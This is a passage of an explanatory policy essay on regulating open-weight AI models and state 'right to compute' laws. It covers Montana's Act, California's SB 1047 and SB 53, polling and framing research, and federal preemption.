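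People who value open models because they strengthen American industry can accept these limits, but people who believe in a right to run any lawful software can't easily accept restrictions based on a model's country of origin. The limits would also restrict access to some of the highest-ranked open models. According to Bot Mutiny, the best American open model ranked tenth in a list the committees consulted, behind six Chinese ones. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

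### Options between a ban and no rule

Amodei prefers mandatory testing before release, with an exemption for less capable models such as those from start-ups and universities. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed starting with a voluntary system, in which laboratories would submit models to a standards body up to 30 days before release. According to Clark, submission could become a legal requirement once the tests had proved reliable. The letter's signatories also support testing but want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open models would favour closed ones.

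Testing could turn into a ban on the most capable open models. For a test to be realistic, testers have to assume that someone will remove the safeguards, so a model with dangerous underlying abilities would fail however well its developer had trained it to refuse harmful requests. Alexander finds Anthropic's position ambiguous because Amodei supports open models without dangerous capabilities, but the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Amodei points to research on training methods that might make open models safer.

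Under Montana's standard, a state could defend testing models before release by arguing that no milder rule can recall a model once it has been published. The state would have more trouble showing that testing works if people could download an untested Chinese model instead. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate to prevent biological weapons. Without that cooperation, a strict American test could push companies towards the Chinese models that worry the House chairmen.

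Staged release is less restrictive. A developer first offers a model through its own service, where it can watch for misuse, and publishes the weights later. Moonshot planned an 11-day gap for K3, and the British and American institutes published their preliminary assessment before the planned release date. A law could require a longer gap and give defenders early access, and users would still get the weights eventually. This fits Lambert's view that the closed models' lead of several months is a useful buffer. But a delay helps only with weaknesses that defenders can repair in time, and the institutes had no power to stop the release even if they found something alarming.

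Liability would let developers publish without permission but make someone pay for any harm. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach, according to an Axios report that Lambert quotes. American courts can reach a cloud company more easily than they can reach Moonshot. Stout also thinks companies that provide access are often best placed to detect abuse, though he opposes Ball's idea of discouraging the use of Chinese models through vague official warnings. Liability for hosts would not cover people who run models on their own machines, and no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

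Alexander would wait before restricting open-weight models. He expects the first serious AI-assisted crime to be fairly small and to provoke governments into acting, so he thinks safety advocates should save their political influence for the risk of AI taking control. He admits that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that the first attack might not be small. Waiting also has a drawback specific to open weights, because a ban passed after the attack would not remove the model that made it possible.

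## Whether the rights framing changes what lawmakers can pass

Scott Alexander wants safety advocates to save their political influence because AI restrictions are hard to pass. Campaigners for a right to compute want to make these restrictions even harder to pass by making a vote to limit AI a vote against a right.

The rights framing matters only if legislators pass weaker rules than they would have if the same opponents had talked only about cost, innovation and foreign competition. A safety bill opposed by campaigners for a right to AI access may fail for reasons unrelated to their language. The framing could weaken rules by persuading voters, leading committees to demand more evidence, or making cities and agencies fear lawsuits. It could also create a group of voters whom legislators fear, or lead drafters to exempt more people.

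### Persuading voters

*Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance* (Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, 1997) reports the classic experiment on rights framing, in which participants watched one of two local news stories about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One story treated the rally as a free speech issue and the other as a disruption of public order. People who watched the free speech story were more willing to tolerate the Klan. A second experiment, which used a simulated electronic news service, had the same result.

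The free speech story worked by changing how important public order seemed, not by reminding people of free speech, which came to mind about equally easily in both groups. A message about the right to compute that worked the same way would have to make people care less about AI safety.

Other researchers found that such effects can be large but fragile. In a 2004 study by the political scientists Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault, 85 per cent of people would let a hate group hold a rally when the question stressed free speech, and 45 per cent when it stressed public safety. When people heard both arguments, they mostly relied on their own values. Amsalem and Zoizner, in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes, small effects when people saw competing frames, and negligible effects on behaviour. Voters usually hear both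 sides of a debate over a bill, so the smaller effects are the better guide to how they will respond.

The speaker also matters. In *Who Said What?*, Hartman and Weber ran an experiment with 274 people about another proposed Klan rally. Among people who identified strongly with an ideology, the framing worked only when the speaker shared that ideology. Rights framing from a free-market think tank may therefore appeal to committed conservatives but have little effect on committed liberals. That would fit the near party-line vote in the Montana House, but not the unanimous vote in the Senate.

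No known experiment has tested the phrase "right to compute" on voters. The closest evidence comes from polls that vary the wording of questions about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, support for oversight among 1,007 likely voters ranged from 59 to 78 per cent across eight wordings. The institute campaigns for regulation and may not have chosen the wordings its opponents would. It also found that 57 per cent would ban a local data centre built without AI-specific rules, but only 38 per cent preferred a ban when the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards. That drop isn't purely a framing effect, because the second question offered a different choice.

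Rights language polls better when the subject is political speech. *Voters strongly support prioritizing freedom of speech in potential AI regulation* (2025), a poll of 2,005 registered voters by the free-speech group FIRE, found that 47 per cent put protecting political speech first, even if some deceptive content got through, and 81 per cent worried that officials would abuse rules on election-related AI content to suppress criticism. But these questions were about political messages, and someone who doesn't trust the government to police speech may still want it to inspect an AI laboratory. People may also not extend their ordinary free-speech values to AI. In a 33-country survey by the think tank The Future of Free Speech, described in an article on FIRE's website, fewer than half of respondents in each country supported letting AI generate content that might offend religious beliefs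 or insult the national flag.

### What the polls show

A year and a half after Montana's law, most Americans wanted more regulation of AI:

- In October 2026, 76 per cent of 2,980 Americans told University of Southern California researchers that government was doing too little to regulate AI, according to Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*. That included 68 per cent of Republicans and 73 per cent of people who use AI every day.
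- Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 66 per cent in favour of more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12 per cent in favour of less.
- In September, 64 per cent of 2,140 adults thought AI was developing too quickly, as Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports. Large majorities in both parties wanted government to make human control of AI a priority.

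These polls make it unlikely that rights language has turned the public against regulation in general. They don't show that voters reject a right to compute, because someone can want the government to audit OpenAI and also believe that it should leave home computers alone.

Competition with China, the campaigners' other main theme, hasn't turned most voters against stricter rules either. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in April 2026 that most voters would choose stricter rules even if America might lose its lead. Support was lower among Republicans than Democrats, but more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a seven-country experiment on support for different features of AI regulation, found that people on average preferred safety to innovation and government authority to private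 authority.

Public support alone doesn't pass bills. Navigator Research found that 21 per cent of Americans put AI among their top five issues for the president and Congress. This was three times the share in December 2025, but far below the 61 per cent who chose inflation and the cost of living. A legislator who votes against a popular AI bill can still expect most voters to judge them on other issues, which gives lobbyists plenty of room to influence the vote.

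### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature passed a strict safety bill in 2024 and a much milder one in 2025. If rights language strongly influenced lawmakers, that change might reflect it.

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It required developers to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million in damage. The attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules.

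OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture capital firm a16z and many start-up founders opposed the bill, as did several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. They argued that it would drive companies out of California and that AI safety was a job for Congress. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned that it would hurt universities and open-source developers. A company that published a model's weights couldn't control what strangers did with a modified copy, so it might stop publishing. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did Elon Musk. Anthropic wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

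Each side had a poll that supported its position. A survey for the California Chamber of Commerce described the bill as creating a new state agency and possibly pushing companies to leave, and found more opposition than support. The AI Policy Institute described the bill's safety purpose and found clear majorities in favour. Opponents could evidently describe the bill in a damaging way without mentioning anyone's rights.

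Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. His veto message didn't rely on a right to own or use computers.

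A right-to-compute law can't have influenced the veto of SB 1047, because Montana passed the first one more than six months later. Rights language probably contributed little. Stephen Cobb used it to object to the bill, but he had far less influence in Sacramento than the state's largest technology companies. The open-source argument came closest to a claim of individual freedom, and it may have mattered, since it let academics and small developers oppose the bill for their own reasons. But they mostly argued that open models are useful, and a legislator can weigh that usefulness against safety without deciding whether anyone has a right to the models.

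Newsom then asked Li and two other experts to lead a working group. Its 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener built SB 53 around similar ideas. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 makes companies publish their safety plans, but it leaves out the shutdown requirement, the ban on releasing dangerous models and the identity checks on cloud customers. A right to compute would have put most of those omitted provisions at risk, so lobbying and expert advice achieved much of what the campaigners wanted without such a right.

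### Changing what a committee asks for

Adam Thierer says that a right to compute reverses the burden of proof. A committee considering a limit on AI would then ideally start by asking the limit's supporters for evidence.

The working group's report shows that legislators can ask for evidence without recognising a right. It also takes a broader view of evidence than the campaigners do. The report notes that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do terrible damage, and that legislators could likewise rely on experiments, simulations and experience in other fields. ALEC, by contrast, wants a right of access that would make agencies concentrate on proven threats.

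Montana should be the best place to see whether an enacted right changes how committees handle AI bills, but its legislature meets in regular session only in odd-numbered years, and the 2025 session ended about two weeks after Governor Gianforte signed the Act. The session that starts in January 2027 will be the first in which legislators consider AI bills with the right already in force. They can ignore it, since one legislature doesn't bind the next, but opponents of a bill will be able to cite a standard that Montana has adopted.

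Elsewhere, the rights framing hasn't stopped legislatures from passing safety laws. New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025, and in July 2026 Illinois went further than California by adding independent audits. These states are an imperfect test, because neither had a strong right-to-compute campaign. Montana is also an imperfect test of whether the framing blocks safety laws, because it has no frontier laboratories and probably wouldn't have passed a law like California's anyway.

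Republican-led states have also regulated AI. In *Debunking The Deregulators*, Winters and Weiland (2025) counted 219 AI bills that became law in 2025, 136 of them (62 per cent) in states that Donald Trump won in 2024. Montana, which created a right to compute that same year, was among the leading states. ALEC counted only about 118 new laws, so the total depends heavily on what counts as an AI bill. Many of these laws also do very little. In a narrower tracker, Winters and Weiland found 56 bills that would impose general rules on private companies, of which six had passed.

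The substantive Republican laws mostly deal with particular harms. Texas banned developing AI systems intended to encourage suicide or crime, and Utah restricted what mental-health chatbots may do with their users' information. Supporters of a right to compute could accept most such rules because they punish harmful uses and do not limit computing power. The right may therefore steer conservative legislators towards regulating uses rather than training, though they already leaned that way.

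### Frightening cities and agencies

The evidence is better for deterrence, because local officials in Yellowstone County and Ohio have described it themselves, and state gun laws deterred the Des Moines city council in much the same way.

But the threat of a lawsuit doesn't always work. The city of Missoula and Missoula County both restricted data centres in 2026, while the Act was in force. Officials with determined voters and capable lawyers may take the risk, particularly since the Act doesn't entitle a winning company to damages or legal fees. If CubCloud AI wins its case, more towns will probably hesitate.

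This kind of deterrence comes from what a law requires, not how it is framed. A statute that required towns to prove a compelling interest would worry their lawyers just as much if it were called the Data Centre Investment Act. The word "right" may have helped Montana's bill pass, but the word alone gives companies no grounds to sue.

For AI safety, state agencies matter more than towns. An agency considering rules on AI agents or identity checks might drop them to avoid a lawsuit, and the public might never find out. No such case is known in Montana, whose agencies have had little reason to write rules for frontier developers.

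### Building a constituency

Rights can last because the people who benefit from them organise to keep them. The NRA turned gun ownership into an identity, and its members voted accordingly. A right to compute would need a similar base of organised voters to outlast the think tanks that proposed it.

Many people use AI, but they don't seem to want their access protected from regulation. Navigator Research found that 62 per cent of frequent users, and 57 per cent of people who say they love AI, favour more regulation. Most of them have never lost access to a model because of a government rule, so they have had no reason to defend it. Support for regulation could fall if a state took away a popular model, especially one that people rely on for work.

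Companies have more to lose, and they can support the cause without a mass membership. In 2025, backers including a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, committed more than $100 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws. That much money can frighten legislators whether or not voters care about computing, but it is a poor substitute for voter support if AI becomes a major election issue. Neither party has much of an advantage on AI yet. Labow reports that 23 per cent of adults trust the Democrats more on the issue, 21 per cent trust the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trust neither.

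### Writing exemptions

When critics complain that a law threatens ordinary people, its drafters can exempt those people. Wiener did this repeatedly with SB 1047. After open-source developers objected, he limited the shutdown requirement to copies of a model that its developer still controlled. A later amendment made clear that a company modifying someone else's model would take on the developer's duties only if it spent at least $10 million on the work. SB 53 then reserved its heaviest duties for the largest companies.

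Start-ups' complaints about cost encouraged these changes, and complaints about individual freedom may have too. Their effects are hard to separate because an exemption for small developers satisfies both. Large companies also seek exemptions for themselves. McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies are trying to write chatbot safety rules that exclude some of their key products.

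The campaign could even make safety laws easier to pass. A legislator who exempts hobbyists, universities and home users can reply that the law doesn't threaten them, which leaves a few very rich companies as the remaining opponents. The exemptions are good for individual access and reduce safety only a little for now, since only those companies can train the most capable models. The tradeoff would get worse if dangerous models became cheap to train.

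### Federal preemption

Companies that dislike state AI laws have a more direct remedy than a right to compute. They can seek to have the federal government override those laws. Congress has been reluctant to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, after many Republican governors had objected to losing their power to protect children and consumers.

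President Trump tried again with an executive order on December 11, 2025. It created the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force to sue states, directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. The order couldn't cancel any state law by itself. Six months later, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026). The task force has had some success, since Colorado repealed its law on algorithmic discrimination after the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit.

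The draft House bill that Law360 described in June 2026 came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It paired federal safety duties with a three-year bar on some state laws, which gave each side something. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but noted that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it. Congress had not passed the bill by early December, and if it isn't law when the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to start again.

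Preemption would do more than a right to compute to protect developers from state safety laws, because a state couldn't save a preempted law by proving it necessary. But a right to compute has a political advantage. The governors who fought the moratorium objected to Washington limiting the states, whereas a right to compute is a limit a state places on itself and its towns. The right also doesn't expire after three years. If federal preemption keeps failing, companies may put more effort into state right-to-compute bills.

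### Whether rights make compromise harder

Harvard law professor Mary Ann Glendon argued in *Rights Talk* (1991) that Americans tend to state rights in absolute terms and say little about the responsibilities that come with them. When both sides of a dispute do this, each sees compromise as giving up something it is owed, so neither has much reason to look for common ground. On this view, talk of a right to compute would turn a practical argument about how much testing a model needs into an argument about freedom.

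Jamal Greene of Columbia Law School puts more of the blame on judges. In *How Rights Went Wrong* (2021), he argues that American courts decide too many cases by asking who has a right, after which the holder usually wins and everyone else gets almost nothing. He compares abortion law in the United States and Germany. In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the Supreme Court recognised the woman's right and held that the fetus had no constitutional rights. Germany's constitutional court held that the state must protect the fetus but also respect the woman's rights. German legislators eventually let women who have had counselling end an early pregnancy without punishment.

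Greene proposes recognising more rights and balancing them, as courts in Germany and Canada do with a proportionality test. The judge checks that a rule has a proper aim, that it helps to achieve that aim and that no milder rule would work as well, then weighs its benefits against the burden on the right. Under this test, a duty to report accidents would need only a modest justification, while a licence requirement for training models would need a much stronger one. This approach answers a good part of Glendon's concern, and it would suit AI, where rules can require anything from filling in a form to stopping a training run. But Montana's Act applies one demanding standard to all these rules.

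The votes so far give little evidence that the rights framing itself hardens conflict. New Hampshire's committees voted unanimously both when they supported the bill and when they shelved it. In Ohio the dispute became bitter, but mainly because of electricity bills and noise. Glendon and Greene wrote about rights that millions of people already cared about, whereas a right to compute may be too unfamiliar to provoke anyone.

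Conflict is more likely where opponents also claim rights. Ro Khanna's Data Center Bill of Rights would let communities reject any data centre and would stop their state from overruling them, according to TechRadar. It also calls for public reports on electricity demand, noise, health and rents, and for ways to recover subsidies. It is a House resolution with no legal force. If Congress made it law, residents near Missoula would have a right to refuse a data centre even though its owner had a right to build it unless the government could show a compelling reason to stop it.

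Politicians in both parties have used rights to argue for regulating AI, so calling something a right doesn't settle whether conservatives will support or oppose regulation. The Biden White House published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in 2022, which included protection from unsafe systems and access to a human alternative. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, proposed an AI bill of rights for citizens in December 2025. Texas's AI law forbids developing a system solely to infringe people's constitutional rights.

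Montana's constitution already guarantees a competing right to a "clean and healthful environment". In *Held v. State* (2024), the Montana Supreme Court relied on that right to strike down a law that kept officials from considering greenhouse gas emissions in environmental reviews. A city defending a limit on data centres could argue that protecting its residents' water and air is a compelling interest because the constitution makes it one. The company challenging the limit would rely on a statute, so a judge who took both rights seriously would have to balance them in the way Greene recommends.
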